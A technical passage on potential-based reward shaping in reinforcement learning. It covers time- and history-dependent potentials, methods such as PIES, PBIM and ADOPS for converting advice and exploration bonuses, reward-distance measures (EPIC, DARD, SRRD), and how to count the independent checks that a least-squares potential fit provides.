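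The rule about arrival times matters when a designer fades out a bonus during training. Suppose the weight on the bonus drops from 1 to 0.5 just as the agent enters a state with potential 10, and γ = 0.9. If the code multiplies the whole bonus by the weight, the agent receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the state but gives up only 5 on leaving, which is 4.5 after discounting, so it keeps a net 4.5. Multiplying each state's potential by the weight at the time the agent arrives there avoids this.

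Adding a time index to a regression on a fixed bonus gives each pair of state and time step its own unknown. Paths of different lengths to the same state then no longer constrain each other, because they end at different unknowns. In the earlier task, the agent goes from S straight to the terminal state T or takes a detour through M, with a bonus of 1 per step. The direct route reaches T at step 1 and the detour reaches it at step 2. With Φ(S, 0) = 0, the values Φ(T, 1) = Φ(M, 1) = 1.11 and Φ(T, 2) = 2.35 fit the bonus perfectly, even though the detour earns almost twice as much in bonuses.

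Even if the potential depends on time, two paths that start in the same state at the same time and meet again after the same number of steps must have the same total bonus. In the two-state example, A→B→A and A→A→A both return to A at step 2, but their totals are 1 and 0, so no potential that depends only on state, or on state and time, can produce both.

Fixing the potential of T at zero at every time step restores the comparison between the direct route and the detour. If the bonus does not itself depend on time, requiring Φ to be bounded and zero at terminal states usually makes the time index redundant in an exact fit. Under these two conditions, −Φ(s, t) equals the total bonus of any run from s. That total is the same whenever the run starts, so Φ cannot vary with t.

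Tasks that end at a fixed time are an exception. Suppose the two-state task stops after 10 steps and every step earns a bonus of 1. Every policy receives the same total of 6.51, so the bonus is harmless, but no state potential fits it, because the last step and the earlier ones require different values of Φ(A). The potential

Φ(s, t) = −(1 − γ¹⁰⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γ)

fits exactly, rising from −6.51 at the start to −1 before the last step and 0 at the end. In such a task, the time remaining affects what the agent can still earn, so it belongs in the state anyway.

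### Potentials over whole histories

The widest possible class gives a separate potential to every history, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far. Two different histories never merge, so they form a tree in which exactly one arrow leads to each history. Starting from any value at the root, one can work outwards with

Φ(history after the step) = [F + Φ(history before the step)] / γ.

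Every bonus then fits exactly, including the one that sent the bicycle round in circles.

The resulting potential is a running total of the bonuses collected so far, with interest added at each step. If an agent moves back and forth from A and receives bonuses of 1, 0 and 1, the potential goes from 0 to 1.11, 1.23 and 2.48. After 100 steps, it is about 198,000. Such a potential is unbounded on endless runs and usually nonzero at the end of runs that finish. If the regression fixes it at zero there, an exact fit requires every run from the same start to have the same total bonus, and the harmful bonuses again leave a residual.

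A summary of the history can still be a valid part of the state. Bahrpeyma points out that potentials indexed by the current step of a plan, or by the agent's belief about where it is, are fixed functions over an enlarged state, though they may look dynamic. The flag that records whether the agent has the key is another example. Many different runs share the same flag value, so the regression can still compare them.

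### Learning a potential from arbitrary advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues used action- and time-dependent potentials to convert a hand-written bonus, which they call advice, during training. Their agent learns two tables at once, one for the usual action values and one for Φ(s, a). It learns Φ by temporal-difference updates with the negated bonus, −F, as the reward, while following the policy of the main task. Instead of the written bonus, the agent receives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), computed with the latest Φ for the next state-action pair and the previous Φ for the current one. Once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, this equals the written bonus on average. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can act greedily on its learned action values with no correction.

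The first test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The advice was a bonus of 1 for every step right or down. Each of the 50 runs had 100 episodes of at most 10,000 steps. An agent that received the advice directly got worse over time because it found a loop where it could keep collecting the bonus. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one with no advice.

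The other task was cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction in which the pole leans. Harutyunyan and colleagues report these average numbers of steps for the last tenth of each run:

| Method | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5,115 | 5,115 |
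| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as Φ(s, a) without learning | 8,618 | 80 |
| State potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly did little harm here because the goal is to prolong the episode, so looping forever to collect a bonus can also be good behaviour. The learned potential did best in both columns. Neither experiment used bad advice, so neither tested whether the agent could recover from it.

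### The error in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this method can change the optimal policy. The original proof sums the bonuses from the start of the run and gets a shift of −Φ₀(s, a) in the action values, which is zero if Φ starts at zero. But an agent at step t compares returns from step t onwards, and the bonuses from then on sum to −Φₜ(s, a). By then the agent has learned nonzero potentials that differ between actions, so it has to act greedily on Q plus the current potential, Φₜ. With a potential over states alone, this error would not matter, because Φₜ(s) is the same for every action.

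To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a limit of 100 steps per episode. The bad advice was a bonus of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. The corrected method, which adds Φₜ back, converged to the optimal policy.

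They then reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the optimal policy, but it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The first advised step shows how this can happen. All potentials are zero, so the agent receives no bonus. If the learning rate for Φ is 0.1, the update then lowers Φ for the advised action to −0.1, and that action looks 0.1 worse than the others when the agent adds Φ back. More generally, positive advice keeps pushing Φ down, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier bonuses added.

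Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the negated advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Since −Φ is the expected total of future advice, the agent at first favours actions that lead to more advice. Once ξ is zero, only the base reward matters.

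In the 2 × 2 grid, PIES reached the optimal policy even with bad advice, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice. With good advice, the gain was clearer on the 20 × 20 grid and on a version of cart-pole limited to 200 steps. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the advice, using 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the 2 × 2 grid. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

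### Converting exploration bonuses

More recent work applies similar ideas to intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses that the training code itself generates, usually for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so they are not functions of a single transition.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, start from the fact that any sequence of bonuses is a difference of potentials. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the run. Then the bonus at step t is Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which has the potential-based form with Φₜ = −Uₜ. The optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ, where N is the length of the run, does not depend on the action at step t. Most exploration bonuses do not meet this condition.

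Their method, PBIM, meets this condition by changing only the last step, where it replaces the bonus with a penalty. The penalty is the sum of all earlier bonuses, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent received it. If the bonuses on the first three steps of a four-step run are 1, 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty on the fourth step is 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9 = 2.48, which makes the discounted total zero. This penalty equals the account balance in the history example. The guarantee requires that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions, so it covers most exploration bonuses but not rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent's future actions can influence its surroundings.

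The agent can temporarily learn that reaching the end of an episode is bad if the deduction there is large. A normalised version reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus from the bonus at each step. A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus earlier, for instance D steps after the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based bonus that meets their condition.

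They tested both methods on DoorKey-8×8 with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent revisits a position within an episode. These are some of the results at γ = 0.995 with the largest bonus, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps:

| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Exploration bonus as written | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
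| PBIM | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The exploration bonus helped the agent find the goal but also gave it a reason to delay reaching it. Subtracting the bonus after 10 steps removed most of the delay and sped up learning. PBIM without normalisation has the same guarantee about optimal policies, but the agent learned nothing useful with it.

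Long episodes are harder for these methods. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, compensating for discounting over a full episode multiplies an early bonus by about 10¹⁹. The PBIM agents learned to stand still and never scored. GRM agents scored less than agents that received the unmodified exploration bonus. PIES agents did well early in training, but their scores fell as the bonus faded out.

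Their own method, ADOPS, is not potential-based. It estimates future base reward and future bonus separately, and changes the bonus only where the bonus would affect the choice of action. If an action is worse than the current policy on base reward alone but the bonus would make it look as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus. If an action is at least as good on base reward but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on stable policies, roughly those the agent would keep after trying a different action in one state.

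ADOPS scored significantly higher than PBIM, GRM and PIES. A variant that phases in the correction during training also beat the unmodified exploration bonus (p = 0.038). Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS allows bonuses that no potential-based method can produce, using F = R as their example. This bonus, which doubles the base reward, had a residual share of 0.75 in the two-state task and did no harm. But to identify such bonuses as harmless, ADOPS has to estimate how good each action is for the base task, which a regression on the bonus alone cannot do.

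### Which potentials to allow in a test

To check whether a bonus is safe, a designer should fit a potential that depends only on the state, is bounded, and is zero at terminal states. The state should include everything the bonus code reads, such as the previous action or a flag for the key, and the time remaining if the task ends at a fixed time. The agent needs to observe the same variables, because the guarantee applies to policies that can depend on them.

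Potentials over actions or full histories are useful for converting a bonus, provided the training code also makes the matching correction, such as adding Φ(s, a) back or subtracting the accumulated bonus before the run ends. They are nearly worthless for testing a bonus because a perfect fit exists whatever the data. Any bounded bonus has an action-value function when γ is below 1, and a history potential can record any sequence of bonuses as a running balance. Even a state potential can fit perfectly regardless of the bonus if the log contains too few independent checks.

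## What the observed transitions can and cannot settle

Suppose again that the potential has one free number for each non-terminal state and is zero at terminal states. Each recorded transition gives one equation for the potential, but each new non-terminal state adds an unknown that can be adjusted to satisfy an equation. If the log has too few equations for its unknowns, the regression reproduces any bonus perfectly, even a harmful one. The shape of the transition graph determines whether the fitted potential is unique and how much the fit tests whether the bonus can be derived from a potential.

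### When the data fix the potential

If two potentials have the same fitted part on every recorded transition, their difference D satisfies D(s) = γD(s') on each one. Moving forwards along a transition therefore divides D by γ, and moving backwards multiplies it by γ. Ignoring direction, the recorded transitions join the states into one or more connected pieces. Within a piece, the value of D in one state determines its value in all the others.

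At γ = 1, D is constant within each piece, so the data determine the potential there up to a constant. If a piece contains a terminal state, the constant is determined too.

If γ is between 0 and 1, a closed walk can show whether the potential is unique. The walk starts at s, follows arrows in either direction and returns to s. If it uses f arrows forwards and b arrows backwards, D(s) must equal γᵇ⁻ᶠD(s). When f and b differ, D(s) must be zero, and so must D everywhere else in the piece. The potential is therefore unique unless every closed walk in the piece has as many forward as backward arrows and the piece contains no terminal state, in which case one free direction remains.

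Jenner and colleagues prove that the potential is unique for γ below 1 when every state lies on a directed loop. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If an agent goes from S to X and then waits in X, S lies on no loop, but the waiting step determines Φ(X), and the step from S then determines Φ(S).

A free direction matters to a designer who wants to read the potential as a guess about which states are good. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the log contains only a step from A to B with a bonus of 1 and a step from B to C with a bonus of 0. All three of these potentials fit exactly:

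| Φ(A) | Φ(B) | Φ(C) | Order of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.23 | C higher |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| −2 | −1.11 | −1.23 | B higher |

At γ = 1, changing the free constant would shift the potentials of all three states by the same amount and preserve their order. With discounting, the observed transitions don't determine even the order. In such cases, many least-squares routines return the potential whose values have the smallest sum of squares, a criterion unrelated to the designer's intent.

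### Counting independent checks

The rank of the matrix M is the number of independent equations that a choice of potential can always satisfy. It equals the number of non-terminal states minus the number of pieces with a free direction. Every distinct transition beyond the rank is an independent check:

independent checks = distinct transitions (s, a, s') − rank of M.

Some small logs show how the count behaves:

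| Log | Distinct transitions | Checks, γ below 1 | Checks, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step run that never revisits a state | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One directed loop of ten states | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| One diamond | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two actions leading from s to the same s' | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both states of the two-state task, all moves and waits | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Five ten-step episodes that share only a start and a terminal state | 50 | 4 | 4 |
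| 10 × 10 grid, steps right and down only | 180 | 81 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 grid, steps to all neighbouring cells | 360 | 260 | 261 |

A potential can fit any run that never revisits a state, because we can choose its values one step at a time. A potential over whole histories can fit any run in the same way. If the run ends in a terminal state, we set the potential to zero there and choose the earlier values by working backwards.

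A potential can also fit the bonuses around a directed loop exactly, which is more surprising because bad bonuses do their damage through loops. Take four states in a ring, with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 1, 0 and 0, much like the bicycle that earned a bonus on half of each circle. The potentials −5.52, −5.03, −4.48 and −4.97 reproduce all four bonuses. At γ = 1 no potential could do this, because the bonuses around the loop would have to sum to zero. With discounting, their sum only determines the level of the potentials. If the log also contains one waiting step in the first state, with a bonus of 0, that step requires a potential of zero there instead of the −5.52 that the loop requires, so the residual share rises from 0 to 0.12.

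In the diamond, the single check is that the curl is zero. For k episodes that share only their start and terminal states, the checks require all k discounted totals to agree, which gives k − 1 conditions. The same holds if the episodes end in different terminal states, because all terminal potentials are zero. The grid where the agent only steps right or down has 81 checks and 81 unit squares, each of which is a diamond.

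The checks are easy to count when γ is below 1 and every non-terminal state in the log has at least one recorded exit. Following recorded transitions from any state then leads to a terminal state or a loop, so no free direction remains. The number of checks equals the number of surplus exits, meaning all exits from a state beyond its first.

A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment therefore never produces a check, however long the log and however many start states it covers, because each state has only one outgoing transition. Whatever F is, the policy's value function for the reward −F satisfies every equation exactly. Someone who tests a bonus on evaluation runs of a fully trained agent in a deterministic simulator is thus likely to see a perfect fit whether or not the bonus is potential-based.

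The number of checks also gives a baseline for the residual share. If the bonuses were drawn independently from one distribution symmetric around zero, and all transitions had equal weight, the average share would be the number of checks divided by the number of distinct transitions. For the five episodes in the table this is 4/50, or 0.08, so even noise would look almost potential-based. On the full grid the baseline is 0.72, so a share of 0.08 there would be evidence of structure.

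### A residual can refute but not confirm

Adding a transition to the log adds a squared error to the objective J. If the earlier transitions keep their weights, this cannot lower J for any potential, so it cannot lower the minimum of J. The same holds when the transition introduces new states, because their potentials do not appear in the errors for earlier transitions.

In the two-state task with a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B and γ = 0.9, the minimum sum of squared residuals grows as the log includes more transitions. With only the two moves between states, the sum is zero because the two potential values can fit both transitions exactly, which leaves no transition to test the fit. Adding the waiting step in A raises the sum to 0.185, and then also adding the waiting step in B raises it to 0.251.

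A nonzero residual on even a handful of transitions shows that no potential reproduces the bonus across the whole environment, because a potential that did would also reproduce it on those few. More data cannot change this conclusion, provided that the regression uses the right γ, treats terminal states correctly and has every variable the bonus code reads. A residual of zero confirms the potential form only on the recorded transitions, and the bonus may still depart from it on others.

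The residual share can rise or fall as transitions are added, because each new transition also adds its squared bonus to the denominator. Suppose the agent in the two-state task once steps from B to a new state C, earns a bonus of 3 and never leaves C. The potential of C is free, so the regression fits the new bonus exactly. The sum of squared residuals stays at 0.251, but the squared bonuses now sum to 10, so the share falls from 0.25 to 0.025 even though every conflict remains. The average squared residual per transition can fall for the same reason. The plain sum with fixed weights is therefore a better measure for following a test as data accumulate.

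### Running the bonus code on other transitions

A hand-written bonus is code that the designer can run on any triple (s, a, s'), including transitions that no agent has ever made, so the designer can fill in missing data by running it on more transitions. Researchers who compare learned rewards have a harder problem. A reward learned by a neural network is reliable only near the transitions it was trained on, and a log of rewards from an unknown source contains no values for transitions outside the log.

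The designer must still determine which triples can occur, because the code also returns a number for impossible ones, such as a jump across the map, and that number may be meaningless. Consider a row of four states without discounting, where the bonus is 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. The agent can only step to a neighbouring state, so the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 reproduce the bonus and it is harmless. If the regression also includes jumps of two and three states, the bonus for them is still 1 or −1, but these potentials would require a bonus of size 2 or 3. The residual share becomes 1/6, and the fitted potentials of neighbouring states differ by 0.5 instead of 1. A designer who replaced the bonus with this fitted part would halve a harmless bonus. Any bonus that the code clips to a maximum size can cause the same false alarm.

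Leaving out too many transitions is also a risk, because the environment may change. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid that have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves as intended. When the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ, because one of the rewards has a large penalty next to the shortest route. A regression on transitions from the version without slips would include no data on them. The right set contains every transition that could occur in any environment where the designer wants the guarantee to hold, and no others.

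### Impossible transitions in EPIC and DARD

Published methods for comparing rewards have run into both problems. EPIC removes the potential-based part of a reward by computing a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here A is a random action, and S and S' are random states drawn independently from the same distribution. The expression becomes easier to read with the random states renamed, which does not affect the averages. Call one of them X and the other Y. The canonical value is then the average of

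R(s, a, s') + γR(s', A, X) − R(s, A, Y) − γR(Y, A, X),

which is the curl of a diamond that runs from s to X, through s' on one side and through Y on the other. If R is potential-based, every such curl is zero.

But X and Y can be anywhere. In a grid of 100 cells, at most 4 choices of Y are one step from s, so nearly all of these diamonds contain jumps between non-adjacent cells. Gleave and colleagues include these jumps deliberately, because a transition that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment.

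That choice backfires when the reward is unreliable on impossible transitions, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room: a learned reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, because nothing like it occurs in the data. They propose a different canonical form, DARD, which uses a model of the environment:

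C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

S' is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. This is again an average curl, but every side of each diamond is a possible transition except perhaps the one from S' to S''. On an open grid with four moves, that side still requires a jump of three cells for 7 of the 16 combinations of S' and S''.

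Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a hand-written reward designed to show how they differ. It equals the true reward plus a potential-based term on every feasible transition and random noise on all others. In a task where the agent steers between bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, using data from random actions. The DARD distance was 0, which was correct for that environment, since agents trained on the noisy reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true one (average returns were 12.2 and 9.6, respectively). In a robot-arm task, the EPIC distance was 0.53 and the DARD distance was 0.

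Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, as happens in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards. The differences it relies on are then so small that noise in the reward obscures them. A method based on local differences can miss a lot when the curls are tiny, as they are for the earlier bonus for circling a ring of states.

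Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses some transitions outside the data and that its canonical form can differ from the original reward by more than a potential-based term. The residual of a least-squares fit avoids both problems because it uses only transitions in the graph and always differs from the bonus by a potential-based term.

Another criticism is that a small EPIC distance does not limit an agent's loss as a fraction of the range of returns that the task allows. *STARC* calls a distance that does so "sound", and proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound. Parts of a reward that average out over random next states affect no policy, but they count towards the reward's size, so a large enough part of this kind can make two rewards look similar even if they favour opposite behaviour.

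### Sparse data

Even when every needed transition is possible, the log may not contain all of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) studied how harmful missing transitions are. They note that a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. A method that requires values for all pairs would therefore lack over 96 per cent of them even if the log contained every possible transition.

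The paper's smallest example has eight states and one action. The reward is 1 plus a potential-based term with random potentials between −20 and 20, at γ = 0.5. A correct canonical form should give the same value for a chosen transition whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 random draws, the standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 with full data, 2.84 with about 33 per cent of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing. The usual sample-based formula divides by the number of transitions in a full dataset rather than the number observed, so missing transitions count as zeros and the potentials no longer cancel.

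Least squares would give a residual of exactly zero in all three cases. The reward is potential-based, because with discounting a potential can also produce the constant 1, and an exact fit to all transitions remains exact on any subset. With missing data, the fit rests on much less evidence because there are fewer checks. If the full set has 64 transitions, it gives 56 checks. With 77 per cent missing, about 15 transitions and at least 7 checks remain.

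Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the sparsity-resilient reward distance (SRRD), a canonical form with eight terms that compares longer walks through the graph. Six of the terms use only states that follow one another in the data. The other two can require transitions that are missing from the data, but the method chooses their states so that some of the required transitions are usually present.

A theorem in the paper limits the "relative shaping error", which is the part of the potential that fails to cancel divided by a bound on the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These limits support SRRD less than they seem to, because the leftover potential has the same worst-case limit, 2M, for all three methods. SRRD's relative error has a lower limit because its formula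 has more terms, which makes the bound in the denominator larger. The theorem also assumes that hardly any transitions between successive states are missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold in practice, so the experiments matter more.

The main experiment compared samples from two rewards that differed only by a potential-based term, so the correct distance was zero. The samples came from 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy on a 20 × 20 grid and a version of the bouncing-balls task. SRRD approached zero with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could only step to adjacent cells, the samples covered less than 10 per cent of all pairs, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without removing potentials.

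They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward belonged to, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. But when they added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods did about as well as comparing the rewards without canonical forms.

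One variant of their method uses regression for a different purpose. It predicts the missing reward values from features of the states and actions, then computes the canonical forms as usual. This helped when the rewards were polynomials of the features and hurt when they were random or sinusoidal. The values of a hand-written bonus don't need to be predicted, because the code can compute them.

The choice of policy also affected the results. On a 15 × 15 grid, the SRRD distance between two shaped samples of the same reward ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 across four sampling policies. It was 0.58 with all feasible transitions, although the ideal value is again zero. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. A least-squares fit to all feasible transitions would leave the same residuals for both samples, because they differ only by a potential-based term.

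### Getting more checks

In a small task, the designer can list every possible transition and run the bonus code on each. A residual of zero then confirms that the bonus has the potential form, because every transition has been checked.

For larger tasks, the designer needs to branch from visited states. Many simulators can save their exact state and return to it later, so the designer can go back to a visited state, try a different action, record the result and repeat. Wulfe and colleagues did something similar for DARD. They tried an evenly spaced grid of actions from each state and used the simulator itself to find the next states in the robot-arm task.

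However, branching by a single step is not enough if it only reaches new states. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps to the right across a large open grid, with γ below 1 and no terminal states nearby. The log of this walk contains no checks. Trying all four moves in each visited cell gives 99 checks, all of which involve a step to the left. The steps up and down add none, because they lead to cells with no recorded exits, whose potentials are free to fit any bonus. Also trying all four moves in the cells directly above and below the path brings the total to 701, because the branches now meet and form diamonds.

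In a continuous state space, two branches almost never arrive at exactly the same state. Terminal states solve this problem for tasks that end. From a saved state, the designer can run k different continuations to termination. Their discounted bonus totals must all agree, which gives k − 1 checks even if the runs share no other state.

For runs that do not end, the designer can make an approximate comparison, because a valid potential never exceeds C/(1 − γ) in size, where C is the size of the largest bonus. The totals of two n-step runs from the same state can then differ by at most 2γⁿC/(1 − γ). With C = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit drops below 1 after 29 steps. If one run's total is 1 at that point and the other's is 0, the bonus is not potential-based, even though a free potential could fit both runs exactly. The designer can apply this test to the earlier example of an agent that steps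 to X or Y and stays there, where every curl is zero.

Without a simulator that can reset, a learned model can predict next states, though some may be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned models gave nearly the same DARD distances as the simulator in most cases. The exception was the robot arm with data from an expert policy, where the distances were too low because the rewards were sensitive to small errors in the predicted states.

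Data from several policies help because different policies take different transitions out of the same state, which creates checks on the fit, and because they visit different parts of the task. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what data from a single policy can miss. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. That state lies behind a wall, where random actions rarely lead, and an expert has no reason to go there. The EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with data from random actions, below 0.001 with data from the expert, and 0.40 with a mixture of the two. The larger distance better matched the training results. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

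The same paper tests a distance called NPEC, which involves searching for the closest equivalent reward and is therefore the published method most similar to fitting a potential. Its results depended heavily on the data. One learned reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as another when NPEC was computed on data from random actions, but only twice as far on expert data.

Whatever the source of the data, any report of the result should give the number of checks next to the residual, because a zero residual with 0 checks is a very different finding from a zero residual with 260. The total can still hide gaps, since all the checks may come from one room of a building and none from the corridor outside. Regression software can locate these gaps by computing a leverage for each transition, a number between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to the rank. A transition with leverage 1 has a residual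 of zero whatever its bonus is, so the regression has not tested it. Those transitions are the best places to branch next.

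## Potentials represented by features or neural networks

A table with one potential per state works for small tasks. A simulated bicycle or robot arm has infinitely many states and almost never returns to the same one, so the designer needs a formula that turns any state into a potential. The formula may be a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the state, such as the distance to the goal, or a neural network, which combines such numbers more flexibly and often has thousands of adjustable parameters. The regression can fit only potentials that the formula can produce, so some of the residual may come from the formula's limits rather than from the bonus.

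### The two parts of the residual

Let Φ* be the best potential when every state has its own value, and let r* be its residual. If the formula gives Φ instead, write D = Φ* − Φ. The residual on each transition is then

r*(s, a, s') + [γD(s') − D(s)].

The bracket has the potential-based form, and Jenner and colleagues proved that r* is orthogonal to every term of that form. The weighted products of the two therefore sum to zero, which leaves

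J(Φ) = Σ w r*² + Σ w [γD(s') − D(s)]².

The first sum is the non-potential part of the bonus, which no choice of formula can change. The second is the approximation error, which is above zero if the formula cannot reproduce the fitted part of Φ*, or if the optimiser did not find the parameters that reproduce it. The regression gives only the total of the two sums.

Suppose the features do not distinguish the states A and B of the two-state example, so both get the same potential. The fitted part is then the same number on all four transitions. For the bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, the best number is 0.25, and the squared residuals sum to 0.75. Of this, 0.251 is the non-potential part and 0.499 is approximation error. The bonus built from the potentials 0 and 1 has no non-potential part at all, but it does even worse:

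| Allowed potentials (γ = 0.9) | Share for the hand-written bonus | Share for the bonus built from potentials 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One value for both states | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| A separate value for each state | 0.25 | 0 |

With a restricted formula, a nonzero residual no longer rules out the potential form, because it may come from approximation error. A small residual still shows that the non-potential part is small on the same data, since the approximation error cannot be negative and J(Φ) is therefore never below the non-potential part.

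The fitted part is safe to train on even when it has approximation error. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this to keep improving a learned potential while the agent trains.

In an infinite state space there may be no best potential. Jenner and colleagues prove that the split still works if γ is below 1 and, roughly, the agent can wait in every state. Zhang and colleagues avoid the second condition by counting every limit of potential-based terms as part of the potential side. These limits can include a harmful bonus. An example uses the earlier agent that starts at 0 and moves outwards forever in either direction, now with γ = 0.9 and a single bonus of 1 for the first positive step. Longer runs are rarer in the log, so each step has half the weight of the one before. Suppose the potential is 1/0.9ⁿ at each positive state n up to 20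 and zero everywhere else. It reproduces every bonus except on the step out of state 20, where the residual is 8.2. That step has so little weight that the residual share is about 0.00006. Discounted back to the start, however, the residual is 1, as large as the whole bonus. Moving the cut-off further out shrinks the share towards zero but doesn't reduce the harm.

### Too few parameters or too many

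Features that merge distinct states inflate the residual, as in the table above. It is easy to choose such features by accident. For example, straight-line distance to the goal can be the same on both sides of a wall, even if the walk from one side is ten times as long. With this feature, a bonus based on walking distance would leave a large residual even though it is potential-based.

A network with enough parameters has the opposite problem. In the log of a continuous task, each state usually appears once as the end of a transition and once as the start of the next. The network can take a different value at each of these states, so it can reproduce any bonus, just as a table can on a run that never revisits a state. Fujimoto and colleagues found the equivalent problem in value learning. When they trained networks to minimise the squared Bellman error on data from a different policy, the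 error on that data fell almost to zero, but the networks' values for the same states and actions were far from correct.

In such tasks, the regression can test whether a bonus is potential-based only if the fitted potential is smooth. If two runs pass through nearly the same state, a smooth potential has nearly the same value on both, so their later bonuses must roughly agree. A very flexible network can fit bonuses that disagree by changing steeply between the two runs. Shaping theory sets no limit on this steepness. The designer sets one, often without noticing, by choosing the network's size and training time.

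### What held-out transitions measure

The usual way to detect overfitting is to measure the error on held-out data. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did this for value functions in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They trained agents with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step of experience and tested which measure best identified the setting with the highest return. On a simulated swimming task, the setting with the lowest held-out temporal-difference error ranked 1.36 out of 4 by return on average, compared with 2.44 for the setting with the lowest training error. Over seven tasks, the advantage was much smaller (1.61 against 1.70).

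Held-out error is harder to interpret in value learning than in fitting a potential. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) attributes much of the rise in held-out error to the target network, an old copy of the value network that supplies the training targets. Each update to this copy also changes the targets on unseen transitions. Minimising J directly uses no target network, so a gap between training and held-out residuals means, as usual, that the network does not generalise well.

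A bonus can have a potential even if the fitted potential generalises poorly. Suppose a run visits eleven different states and the designer holds out the fifth of its ten transitions. A table fits the other nine bonuses exactly, but one potential on each side of the gap can still be chosen freely, so the nine bonuses do not determine the held-out one. A network predicts it by interpolating between states. If the prediction is wrong, the error may come from the interpolation, and the bonus may still be potential-based.

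A low held-out residual can be just as misleading. For example, riders on a circular track might receive a bonus of 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step, with γ = 0.99. The state includes the direction of travel, and no rider in the log ever turns round. A potential of −100 for clockwise riders and 100 for anticlockwise riders then fits every bonus exactly, on both training and held-out runs. Yet the bonus strongly favours circling clockwise, as it did on the ring of ten states. If an anticlockwise rider turned and took a clockwise step, the fitted part for that step would be 0.99 × (−100) − 100 = −199, while the actual bonus would be 1.

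Held-out data helps detect memorisation. Holding out whole runs works better than holding out single transitions, because neighbouring steps of a run are so similar. Only transitions of a new kind, such as the turn, can test whether the same potential works across the whole task.

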